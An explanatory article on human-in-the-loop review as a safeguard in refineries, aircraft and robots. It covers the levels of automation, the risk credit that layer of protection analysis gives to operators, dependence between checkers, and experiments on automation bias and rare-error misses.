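# Human-in-the-loop review as a safeguard in robots and industrial automation

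## What it means for a person to approve or refuse a machine's decision

In human-in-the-loop review, a machine proposes an action and cannot carry it out until a person approves it. Engineers use it in refineries, aircraft, remotely operated vehicles and robots, where a wrong command can wreck equipment or injure someone. They do so because computers make mistakes, and a competent person who checks each action beforehand has a chance to catch them. Many machines that once waited for approval now act by themselves, some with a person watching and some without.

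A distillation column is a tall vessel in which a refinery separates liquids by boiling them. A steam valve sets how much heat enters at the bottom. A program might read the column's temperatures, pressures and flows, and calculate that the column would yield more saleable product with the valve 45 percent open than at its present 40 percent. Under human-in-the-loop review, the recommendation appears on an operator's screen, and the valve stays at 40 percent unless the operator accepts. Under monitoring with power to intervene, often called "human on the loop", the program moves the valve to 45 percent while the operator watches and can reverse the change. A designer can add a veto window, a limited time, such as two minutes, in which the operator can refuse before the valve moves. Under direct control, the program's output goes straight to the valve, and no person approves each move.

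Monitoring and direct control can be hard to tell apart. The software vendor Imubit describes a controller that writes its settings to a plant's control system but lets operators take over at any time. This is monitoring if someone follows the controller's moves closely enough to stop a bad one, but it is closer to direct control if the operator on shift has too many other things to watch. In a trial described in the trade publication PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), an AI system ran a distillation column for 35 days without operator intervention. That fact alone doesn't show whether an attentive operator found nothing to correct or nobody was watching.

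Almost as soon as computers reached control rooms, they could either advise an operator or adjust the plant themselves. In 1956 engineers from DuPont and the computer maker Burroughs sent about ten measurements from a chemical process at Niagara Falls down a telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia, which calculated yields and losses. Freilich (1959), in *Process Computer Control Concepts*, called such figures "operating guides". The operator read them and reset the plant's instruments, so the control loop included a person. Other computers moved the set points (the target values that a plant's controllers hold) and left the operator to deal with unusual situations. Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, already had one, which raised efficiency and lowered catalyst costs, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control*. The first industrial robots, which went to work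 at General Motors in 1961, repeated motions that a person had taught them, so people approved a whole routine beforehand and relied on distance or fences once the arm was moving. Approving single actions became a practical question for robots when computers began to choose some of the actions.

Human review was already partly a trial period in the 1950s. Freilich noted that some of the advisory computers could already move set points, and would do so once engineers had enough operating data and confidence. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes the same sequence for an AI platform. Its controllers start in advisory mode so that operators can compare the platform's recommendations with their own intuition before the controllers act on their own.

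### Ten levels of automation

The standard scale for these arrangements comes from work on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) asked how much of the job a computer should take over when a person operates vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. They distinguished ten levels. The table paraphrases the shorter, better-known wording from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) and applies it to the steam valve.

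| Level | What the computer does | The steam valve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator picks a setting and enters it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists every permissible setting |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | The screen lists 43, 45 and 47 percent |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows 45; the operator enters it or doesn't |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The operator presses "accept" and the program moves the valve |
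| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The valve moves after two minutes unless the operator refuses |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The valve moves and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator has to look up the change |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The program reports changes it classes as important |
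| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The valve moves |

The steps between levels vary in size. Between levels 4 and 5, the operator goes from typing a number to pressing a button, and at both levels the valve doesn't move if the operator is absent. From level 7 upwards, the valve moves whatever the operator does, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator finds out.

The large step on the scale is from level 5, where the program acts if the person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless the person vetoes in time. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that this step changes the kind of causal role the person has, although the scale presents it as just one more increment. They call an approval requirement a gate and a veto window a switch. If the operator is on the phone, asleep or busy with an alarm elsewhere, a level 5 program does nothing,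 while a level 6 program does everything it recommends.

Which result is better depends on the process. With the steam valve, doing nothing wastes only a little product, so a failure at level 5 does little harm. If a car is about to hit something, doing nothing lets it crash. Baum and Laux use emergency braking as a boundary case because the car brakes too fast for anyone to veto it. At most, a person can adjust the sensitivity beforehand, where the law allows. They also note that the same car can require confirmation before it changes lanes, choose its route unless the driver overrides it, and brake on its own. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a human is in the loop for the whole machine rather than for each kind of decision.

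The length of the veto window also matters. In the 1978 version of the scale, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but by 2000 the wording had changed to a restricted time. Level 6 covers both a two-minute window on a quiet night and a four-second window during an upset, though four seconds is hardly enough time for a person to check the decision.

Baum and Laux acknowledge a limit of their test, which counts a mandatory sign-off as a gate even when it has become routine. An operator who presses "accept" two hundred times a shift without reading catches no errors, but the valve still cannot move without the operator's approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue" among people who supervise software agents, who stop paying close attention to what they approve.

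### Consent and exception

Aviation arrived at much the same division under other names. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA study (Billings, 1991), defined management by consent as automation that works by itself towards the goals it is given, but needs its manager's consent before it begins each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under management by exception, the automation can perform every action the mission requires, and does so unless the pilot objects. Billings's example of management by consent was the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Billings knew of no earlier example in an aircraft.

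Consent in this sense is broader than approval of each action. The A320's pilot approved the descent, and the automation then made thousands of small corrections that nobody approved. Refinery operators could likewise approve every movement of the steam valve, or approve once per shift a plan for how hard to run the column. With fewer approvals, they have more time to consider each one, but each covers more actions, including some that nobody foresaw when they agreed to the plan.

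Billings favoured consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the system is about to do, and lets them stop an action that is wrong at that moment. Management by exception lowers the workload, but even capable and motivated pilots tire and lose concentration when they have little to do. Billings cautioned that consent had to be informed, and thought more research was needed on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. Designers also could not cure boredom with make-work, since pilots would resent and bypass any task that existed only to confirm that they were still in the cockpit. The FAA's *Automation*, part of the US aviation regulator's design guidance, likewise requires designers to give users relevant and meaningful tasks at every degree of automation, because people cannot passively stay aware of a system's state.

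The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation asks before acting, and the reason they cited most was control. Their preference moved towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot intervenes, when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. These preferences don't show which arrangement prevents more accidents. Giving up approval of unimportant tasks carries little risk, but a rushed and overloaded crew may also be the least likely to notice a wrong action after the automation has taken it.

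### Where in the process the person stands

Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work that automation can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, which a single scale doesn't show. In the refinery, sensors and software collect the readings, a model uses them to estimate what is coming out of the column, the program picks a setting of 45 percent, and a motor turns the valve. Human-in-the-loop review usually puts the person between deciding and acting, with the first two stages fully automatic.

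A system can automate analysis and leave the decision to people. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports on a refinery in Port Arthur, where an AI model predicts dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than operators could before. The operators get a warning and decide which non-critical equipment should stop receiving steam. Because the model doesn't propose an action, they cannot approve one without checking it. A wrong or missing prediction can still mislead them.

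A reviewer who comes in at the decision stage has to work with the results of the earlier stages. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), notes that even software that only makes recommendations has already decided which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them by the time a person sees its output. If the person then accepts that output mainly because a machine produced it (part of what psychologists call automation bias), the decision is in effect automatic. Most of the briefing's cases concern exam grades, policing and medicine, but the argument applies to the steam valve with little change.

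### What the reviewer is there to do, and what that takes

People expect several different things of a reviewer and often don't say which. Mitchell and colleagues trace the expectation that a reviewer will prevent unintended harm to aviation, and the expectation that a reviewer will authorise consequential actions to the debate over autonomous weapons.

- **Catching errors.** A thermometer sticks at a low reading, the program calculates that the column is too cold, and the operator notices that 45 percent would overheat it.
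- **Supplying context.** The recommendation is right on the data, but a crew is about to open a pipe downstream and no sensor records that. The TotalEnergies refinery met a milder version of this problem. A model that predicted the filling of its coke drums, the vessels in which heavy oil cracks into lighter products, was 75 percent accurate, but the timing of a switch between drums also depended on conditions outside the model, and the refinery dropped that use.
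- **Refusing an improper order.** The program correctly carries out what someone has told it to do, and the instruction itself is wrong, for instance a production target that the column can meet only by breaking its emissions permit.
- **Carrying responsibility.** Somebody's name goes in the log beside the decision.

Only the last job, taking responsibility, can be done without knowing about the machine's decisions or stopping any of them. A plant can appoint a responsible person and leave the other three jobs undone, which is why the EDPS warns against adding a human merely to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

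To catch errors, a reviewer needs information of their own. If the operator's screen shows only the readings that the program used, a stuck thermometer can lead both to the same error. A second thermometer, or a call to someone standing beside the equipment, gives the operator some independence, so that a fault that causes the machine to err is less likely to cause the operator to err too. Much of the reliability that engineers can credit to an operator depends on this independence. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that human "can independently see into the loop".

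The reviewer also needs enough competence to know at least roughly what a sensible setting would be. This is hard to ensure because the least competent reviewers welcome advice most. The TotalEnergies pilot included a tool that suggests responses to alarms based on past events. The refinery found it especially valuable for new operators, who are presumably also the least able to recognise a bad suggestion. The refinery had its own experts validate the guidance in advance, across more than 300 of the unit's data points, so part of the review took place without time pressure.

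Time is the easiest condition for engineers to quantify. Ten extra minutes before a pressure dip may be enough for a reviewer to check a gauge and phone the boiler house. The time needed also depends on the number of proposals, since two minutes is ample for one recommendation but far too little for thirty that arrive together.

Operators may also lack the authority to refuse in practice, even when they have it formally. The EDPS notes that they may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to have been right. Small details of procedure can also discourage refusal. In the advisory deployments that Imubit describes, shift supervisors accept or override the recommended moves and record their reasoning when they deviate. Engineers learn a good deal from those records, but if only refusals require a written explanation, agreeing is less work.

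The machine needs a safe state while it waits and after a refusal. Freilich considered this in 1959. If an advisory computer failed, the plant would be no worse off than one without a computer, and a computer that moved set points could be designed to leave the process at its last settings when it failed. Holding the last settings works for a distillation column, at least for a while. An aircraft that has not received consent to descend keeps cruising, which is safe until fuel runs low. A reactor that is losing its cooling has no safe way to wait, so an approval step adds danger. Designers also need to decide what the machine does after a refusal, because a program that repeats its recommendation every ten seconds will probably get it approved eventually.

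### Interlocks and emergency stops

People sometimes confuse review with other safeguards in control rooms and factories, such as interlocks. An interlock is a device or program that blocks a dangerous action without human judgement. On a distillation column, for example, a pressure switch can shut the steam valve when pressure passes a limit, regardless of what the program recommended or the operator approved. An interlock doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it works equally well at any hour, but it covers only the dangers its designers foresaw.

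An interlock can also overrule the person. The A320's flight controls prevent pilots from exceeding set limits on bank and pitch unless they switch off parts of the flight-control computers or fly below the cutoff values for this protection. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, pilots could override the automatic protection by pushing harder on the controls. Billings thought the choice between these designs was fundamental, since hard limits give ultimate command to the designer rather than the pilot, who might need to exceed them in a rare emergency. Pilots had also twice shut off the fuel to both engines of a twin-engine airliner shortly after takeoff, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controllers, and Billings suggested that some pilot actions should perhaps require confirmation too.

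An emergency stop depends on human judgement, but pressing it halts the whole machine, usually after the trouble has begun. Review lets a person refuse a single action before it starts and leave everything else running. An emergency stop also helps only if the machine is safe when halted, as most robot arms are but an aircraft in flight is not.

When a machine has an interlock, the reviewer still has to catch the harmful decisions that the interlock doesn't block. For example, a pressure switch on a column allows any valve setting that keeps the pressure within bounds, even if that setting would spoil a night's production or send hot liquid towards a crew working on an open pipe. The column's instruments would show nothing abnormal in either case, so the operator has to recognise the problem from other information.

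## How engineers calculate the risk a reviewer removes

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how much safety a person adds. Chemical companies, including Dow, developed the method in the 1990s with an industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety. The engineers pick something that can go wrong, called the initiating event, and estimate how many times a year it happens. They multiply that frequency by the chance that each safeguard, or protection layer, fails when needed. That chance is the layer's probability of failure on demand. If a column's steam valve sticks open once in ten years, and the pressure switch that should cut off the steam fails one time in a hundred, the column overheats about once in a thousand years.

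In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event*, Chambers (2020) of the UK's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed a tank that receives petrol from ships 50 times a year. The crew opens the valves to the wrong tank about once in 200 deliveries, or 0.25 times a year. An overfilled tank causes a large explosion only if the vapour gathers in calm air and ignites late, which has a probability of 0.024. Three layers of protection guard against overfilling, and each fails one time in ten: a control-room operator who responds to a high-level alarm, a field operator who separately checks the level, and an automatic trip that stops the flow.

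| | Wrong tank | Stuck level gauge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiating events per year | 0.25 | 0.0137 |
| Calm air and late ignition | × 0.024 | × 0.024 |
| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | × 0.1 | × 1 |
| Field operator's check fails | × 0.1 | × 0.1 |
| Automatic trip fails | × 0.1 | × 0.1 |
| Explosions per year | 0.000006 | 0.0000033 |

The right-hand column starts with a different fault, a level gauge that sticks or reads low while the tank is filling. This fault happens about 18 times less often than a wrong line-up but adds more than half as much risk. The alarm relies on the same gauge, so it stays silent and the operator has nothing to respond to. Chambers therefore enters a failure probability of 1, meaning failure is certain.

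Including three more causes brings the total to about 2.2 explosions per 100,000 years, against a target of one in 10 million years. The plant therefore needs a further safeguard that fails no more than about once in 220 demands. If nobody responded to the alarm, that safeguard could fail no more than about once in 1,800 demands. In this example, the operator's response allows the further safeguard to fail about eight times as often. The figures are typical of studies that Chambers had reviewed over 20 years, though HSE doesn't endorse them for use elsewhere.

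Engineers can multiply the layers' failure probabilities only if the layers fail independently, an assumption that is easy to get wrong. The field operator in Chambers's example has a separate way to measure the level, but stops the flow by triggering the same trip that is supposed to work automatically. If the trip's shut-off valve jams, both layers fail, so the true risk is higher than the table shows.

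### The usual credit for an operator

Engineers usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. This figure covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever the operator uses to make the plant safe. After the Buncefield fuel depot exploded in 2005, British regulators and industry set out how to apply it. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) advises analysts not to assume a failure probability below 0.1 for an ordinary alarm, even if some of its parts are more reliable. If the operators are short of time, analysts should assume that they fail more often.

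The regulator sets stricter requirements when a plant claims that an alarm reduces risk by a larger factor. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten needs more documentation, training and testing than a general alarm. Above a factor of ten, the alarm and the operator's response count as a safety instrumented system and must meet the same standard as an automatic shutdown system. For claims above ten, the Leadership Group wants a specialist to estimate separately how likely the operator is to fail at noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and carrying it out. The equipment users' association EEMUA also includes the operator's action in the risk reduction figure, so a plant cannot justify a higher figure just by buying a better alarm.

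The Leadership Group endorses EEMUA's view that, even then, engineers should not claim a failure rate below one in a hundred demands for any function that depends on an operator. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands write in *How Much Risk Can Safety Alarms Reduce?* that a well-designed alarm with its own display, such as a warning light outside a shed that may contain deadly gas, can reduce risk by a factor of 100, but they consider this difficult to achieve in practice. They would give the operator no credit at all in some plants, for example where alarms come too often or nobody measures how the alarm system performs.

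Engineers most often rule out a person as a safeguard because there is too little time to respond. The available time runs from the alarm to the point of no return. In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, Bridges (2017) recommends that operators be able to finish responding in half that time. They should have more than 5 minutes if they can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 if they have to go out into the plant. Bridges cites estimates from nuclear control rooms that operators have a 90 percent chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and a 99 percent chance within 40. If those estimates hold, an operator with 10 minutes for diagnosis would reach the allowed failure rate of one in ten through failed diagnoses alone, before counting missed alarms or jammed valves.

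The alarm also needs a sensor other than the one whose failure caused the trouble, and the operator needs another way to act on the plant. If a person's mistake caused the trouble, someone else should respond to the alarm. An operator who has just made a mistake may be tired, distracted or working from a bad instruction, and probably still will be when the alarm sounds. Bridges therefore gives no credit to people for correcting their own errors.

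Even a short textbook calculation can wrongly count an operator as a check on their own mistake. Rajeshkumar (2026), in *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, supposes that an operator closes the wrong valve once in ten years, that the plant can tolerate the result once in a thousand years, and that the response to a low-level alarm fails one time in ten. The automatic trip then needs to work nine times out of ten. But the operator who responds to the alarm seems to be the one who closed the valve. By Rajeshkumar's own criteria, that person's response doesn't count as a safeguard, so the trip may fail only once in a hundred demands.

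The alarm should be clear and have a high priority, and someone who knows the written response should always be within hearing. That knowledge fades without practice. Bridges's consultancy starts from an error probability of 0.0008 for a task that people perform many times a day, then multiplies it for conditions such as fatigue and poor communication. In one example, those conditions raise the probability sixfold, and practising the response only twice a year raises it by a further factor of about 16, to 0.079, which is just low enough for the usual credit.

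Bridges wants companies to claim that credit only if drills show operators responding correctly and in time, but some companies assume that a procedure and a training course are enough. In a unit with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses, testing every operator on every response once a year would take 2,600 drills. A nuclear plant that Bridges describes spends about 60 hours per operator per year on such drills, and Bridges thinks that testing a sample could cut the effort by a factor of ten or more.

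### Reviewing a recommendation is a different task

None of these figures describes a person who reviews a machine's recommendations. An alarm interrupts the operator when something is probably wrong, and the plant usually has a written procedure for responding. The recommendation to open the steam valve to 45 percent might be one of dozens in a shift, and it looks the same on the screen whether it is right or wrong, so the operator has to work out whether anything is wrong.

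Doing nothing also has different results for alarms and recommendations. An operator who ignores an alarm lets the accident continue, while one who ignores a recommendation leaves the valve where it is, so the danger in review comes from accepting an unsafe recommendation.

Engineers can use the same method for reviews as for alarms, but they cannot assume the same chance of human failure. They can multiply the frequency of bad recommendations by the chance that the reviewer misses one. They can also require enough time for the review, a separate source of information, and evidence from tests. A plant that wants to assume its reviewers catch nine in ten bad recommendations has to show that they do, perhaps by mixing known bad recommendations into a simulated shift and counting how many the operators accept.

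### When one person checks another

Review is more like a colleague's check of finished work, which engineers are reluctant to give any standard credit for reducing risk. The Leadership Group asks analysts to explain why a checker would spot an error that the person who did the work had missed. Analysts who can't explain this should claim no credit for the check.

Its example is a worker who has to open a valve by hand. If the worker forgets, the check may never happen, because finishing the job prompts the check. If the worker opens the wrong valve and shows it to the checker, the checker confirms that it is open but misses that it is the wrong one. If both rely on the same incorrect drawing, the check has no benefit.

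All three problems apply to a machine. A reviewer who sees only proposed actions has nothing to reject when the machine fails to propose an action it should have. If the screen shows the column the program has selected, the reviewer may check the setting carefully without asking whether the column is the right one. A faulty thermometer that feeds both the program and the operator's display causes the same problem as the incorrect drawing.

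Independent checks seem to be rare even where rules require them. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) cites a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues of nurses who had to double-check medication. The nurses complied more than 90 percent of the time, but only 1 percent of administrations had an independent check, and the study found no significant association between mandatory checks and medication errors. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) found little evidence either way on whether checks work in high-hazard industries. At a British nuclear site, they saw two-person checks turn into a habit. Staff assumed that someone else would spot any error and hesitated to challenge a senior colleague.

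The standard way to put numbers on this comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 as a handbook for nuclear power plants. THERP has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Each level has an equation for the chance that the later action fails, given that the earlier one has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of a single formula:

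chance that the checker also fails = a + (1 − a) × k

Here *k* is the checker's chance of failing if the two people are fully independent, and *a* is the degree of dependence between them, from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to one checker who would miss 10 errors in 100 when working independently and another who would miss 1 in 100.

| Dependence | a | Ordinary checker: errors missed per 100 | Excellent checker: errors missed per 100 |
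| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Low | 0.05 | 14.5 | 6 |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 22.9 | 15.1 |
| High | 0.5 | 55 | 50.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The excellent checker misses a tenth as many errors as the ordinary one when there is no dependence, but nearly as many when dependence is high. Better training would therefore do little for a plant with high dependence, which would gain a lot by giving its checkers a different source of information.

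Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the values of *a*, and recommended that others revise them when data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park have begun to collect such data from students operating a simulated nuclear plant. They estimated degrees of dependence between 20 and 100 percent for eight pairs of actions, which would put every pair above THERP's "moderate" level. But each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about a separate reviewer. Dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the display, which fits the advice to give checkers their own information.

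Adding more checkers helps less than it would if they made errors independently. Three independent checkers who each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a thousand. SPAR-H, a simpler method than THERP, borrows its dependence levels. Guidance on SPAR-H from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, treats a second checker as at least moderately dependent and a third as at least highly dependent. At those minimum levels, the three checkers would together miss about 13 errors in a thousand. The rule applies only to checkers who look over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator could lead them into the same error, for example because they know and trust each other and don't use a form.

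THERP deals with small steps such as pressing buttons and turning switches. It treats dependence as normal, and the analyst has to justify independence. The NRC's guidance on SPAR-H deals with larger actions, treats independence as more likely, and asks analysts to explain what would lead two people to make the same mistake. The usual cause is a wrong idea of the situation that persists until new information corrects it. A reviewer of machine recommendations is probably closer to THERP's assumption, because the recommendation suggests an idea of the situation before the reviewer has formed one. An operator who picks a setting before seeing the machine's would be more independent.

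### A worked example

For example, if a machine proposes 10,000 actions a year and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, it carries out 10 dangerous actions a year without a reviewer. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of them lets 1 through.

Now suppose that 2 of the 10 come from a faulty sensor that the reviewer also relies on. The reviewer accepts both. Of the other 8, the reviewer catches 90 percent and lets 0.8 through, so 2.8 dangerous actions a year reach the equipment. In general:

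dangerous actions carried out = N × p × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)]

*N* is the number of proposed actions, and *p* is the share that is dangerous. *s* is the share of dangerous actions whose cause also misleads the reviewer, and *c* is the share of the remaining dangerous actions that the reviewer catches. The part in brackets is the THERP formula again, with *s* in place of *a*. If a shared sensor causes a fifth of the dangerous actions, this reviewer's dependence is between moderate and high, and the effective catch rate falls from 90 percent to 72 percent.

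With no reviewer, an improved machine that makes a tenth as many dangerous proposals carries out 1 dangerous action a year. The original machine carries out the same number with a fully independent reviewer, and more with a reviewer who relies on the machine's own sensor. So removing a reviewer doesn't by itself show that a system has become more dangerous if the machine has changed at the same time.

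Adding a reviewer would make the improved machine safer still. If the same shares hold, only 0.28 dangerous actions a year would get through. A reviewer who can only refuse actions never adds a dangerous one, so review can't increase this number, and any argument against it has to rest on its other drawbacks.

### When a reviewer lowers total harm

Reviewers also refuse good actions, and every action has to wait for them. Let *H* be the harm from one dangerous action, *r* the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, *L* the loss from each wrong refusal, and *D* the average cost of delay per action, including the reviewer's time. If refusing a dangerous action costs nothing beyond the delay, a reviewer lowers total harm when:

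p × (1 − s) × c × H > (1 − p) × r × L + D

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents per proposed action, and the right side is the cost of the review. In the same illustration, suppose a dangerous action costs $100,000, a wrong refusal costs $200 and the delay costs $5, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 2 percent of good actions. All the reviewers in this table share the faulty sensor.

| Yearly cost | Dangerous actions | Wrong refusals | Delay | Total |
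| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original machine, no reviewer | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Original machine, reviewer | $280,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $370,000 |
| Improved machine, no reviewer | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Improved machine, reviewer | $28,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $118,000 |

The reviewer saves $630,000 a year on the original machine but loses $18,000 a year on the improved one, because review costs almost the same while there is only a tenth as much harm to prevent. Under these assumptions, review breaks even when the machine makes about 1 dangerous proposal in 8,000.

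The break-even point depends on the cost of a dangerous action. If a dangerous action costs $1 million instead of $100,000, the improved machine costs $1 million a year without the reviewer and $370,000 with the reviewer, so review is worth keeping. This favors reviewing the few actions that could do the most damage and letting the machine carry out the rest.

Delay can outweigh the benefit of review even for a poor machine. In the table, waiting costs money but never causes an accident. If waiting for approval had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same $100,000 accident, it would add an average of $100 of harm to each action, as much as the original machine causes with no reviewer. Even a reviewer who caught every dangerous proposal could not lower the total. Waiting carries roughly this kind of risk when a reactor is losing its cooling.

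A total in dollars also doesn't show who bears each loss. The plant's owner pays for refused actions and delays, while a worker beside the column may be injured in an accident. Someone who counts that injury at more than it costs the company will want review to continue well past the company's break-even point.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula treats the catch rate as a fixed property of the reviewer, but someone has to measure or guess it, and it may change when the machine does. Fialkowski and colleagues describe how operators lose confidence in alarms as the share of false ones rises towards half, and their response falls towards zero. False trips don't have this effect on an automatic shutdown system. A reviewer's catch rate can also fall when the machine is nearly always right, because people then have little reason to check it, and experiments have found that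 people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Watson and Sides likewise warn that how reliable a system seems can affect how reliably people check it.

The reviewer's own record could have a similar effect. In the example, the reviewer of the original machine refuses about 200 good actions a year and about 7 dangerous ones. With the improved machine, the reviewer still refuses about 200 good actions a year, but fewer than one dangerous action. A conscientious reviewer who saw those figures might reasonably conclude that they should refuse less often.

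Improvements can also remove the errors that the reviewer was good at catching. Suppose engineers fix the 8 errors in the original machine that had nothing to do with the faulty sensor. The machine now makes 2 dangerous proposals a year, a fifth as many as before, and the reviewer accepts both. The reviewer no longer removes any risk, despite being just as good at the job.

The machine's error rate may also depend on the reviewer. The Leadership Group notes that people may take less care when they know someone will check their work, and a machine's designers could do the same. If they release a version that makes three times as many dangerous proposals because a reviewer will be there, its 30 dangerous proposals a year would lead to 8.4 dangerous actions, nearly as many as the original machine would have carried out without a reviewer.

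Since the catch rate is so uncertain, it may be more useful to calculate how high it would have to be for review to be worth its cost. With the costs in the table, a reviewer of the original machine would have to stop only 9 percent of its dangerous proposals. A reviewer of the improved machine would have to stop 90 percent, but if a fifth of that machine's errors still come from the shared sensor, a reviewer who relies on the sensor can stop at most 80 percent.

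## Experiments on people who check machines

Psychologists build a machine that makes mistakes at planned times, then count how many of them people catch. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, 80 undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for a little over an hour. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times in all.

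Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid was not completely reliable and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and an error of commission when a person follows a machine's instruction even though other evidence contradicts it. Students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, and almost a quarter followed all six.

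The wrong instructions more closely match human-in-the-loop review, because a machine proposed an action and a person had to press the button. These reviewers stopped about 35 percent of the bad proposals, whereas engineers usually assume that an operator who answers an alarm succeeds 90 percent of the time. The correct readings were on the same screen and the students knew they were correct, so a shared faulty sensor can't explain the difference, and an independent source of information doesn't help reviewers who don't look at it.

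The students didn't overrate the aid either. They guessed its instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. But those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table shows how many events each group handled correctly. The middle row was calculated by subtraction.

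| | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. All events counted equally in the simulation, but the aid would have done more harm than good if each of those 12 had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as each of the others. In a refinery, the situations that a program gets wrong may well be the unusual ones, which are often more dangerous.

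### When the machine is steady

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had already tested what makes people stop checking. Their participants, who were not pilots, steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the system missed. The share it missed stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

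People caught about 82 percent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33 percent when its reliability was constant. The researchers called this the first empirical evidence of automation-induced "complacency". But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the system's reliability was constant or variable.

So the participants could see the failures, but missed them when other tasks competed for their attention. Giving a reviewer no other work may not prevent this in a plant, because a night shift is much longer than a laboratory session and an idle reviewer may lose concentration over it, as Billings warned of pilots. Most operators also have other work, because a plant that automates a task usually wants to free some of the operator's time.

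### When errors are rare

A machine that is good enough for a refinery rarely makes a dangerous proposal, and people often miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for targets in artificial images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when 1 bag in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

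The volunteers find a smaller share of targets (the catch rate) when targets are rarer, but they also miss fewer in total. Among 1,000 bags, they would miss 35 targets if there were 500 and 3 if there were 10, so the lower catch rate doesn't mean that rare errors are worse than common ones.

People miss still rarer targets much more often. Players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. They spotted these rare items only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The original machine in the earlier worked example made 1 dangerous proposal in 1,000, or 0.1 percent. If its reviewer caught 27 percent of these proposals instead of 90 percent,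 about 7 dangerous actions a year would reach the equipment instead of 1.

The game also suggests that people catch some kinds of error more reliably than others. An operator who often sees the program misjudge the feed to a column may become good at spotting that mistake but still miss a fault that occurs once in five years.

Experience doesn't seem to prevent these misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts how often targets appear in real cancer screening and baggage checks at well below 1 percent. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect even in novices, perhaps because the lesions were fairly easy to see.

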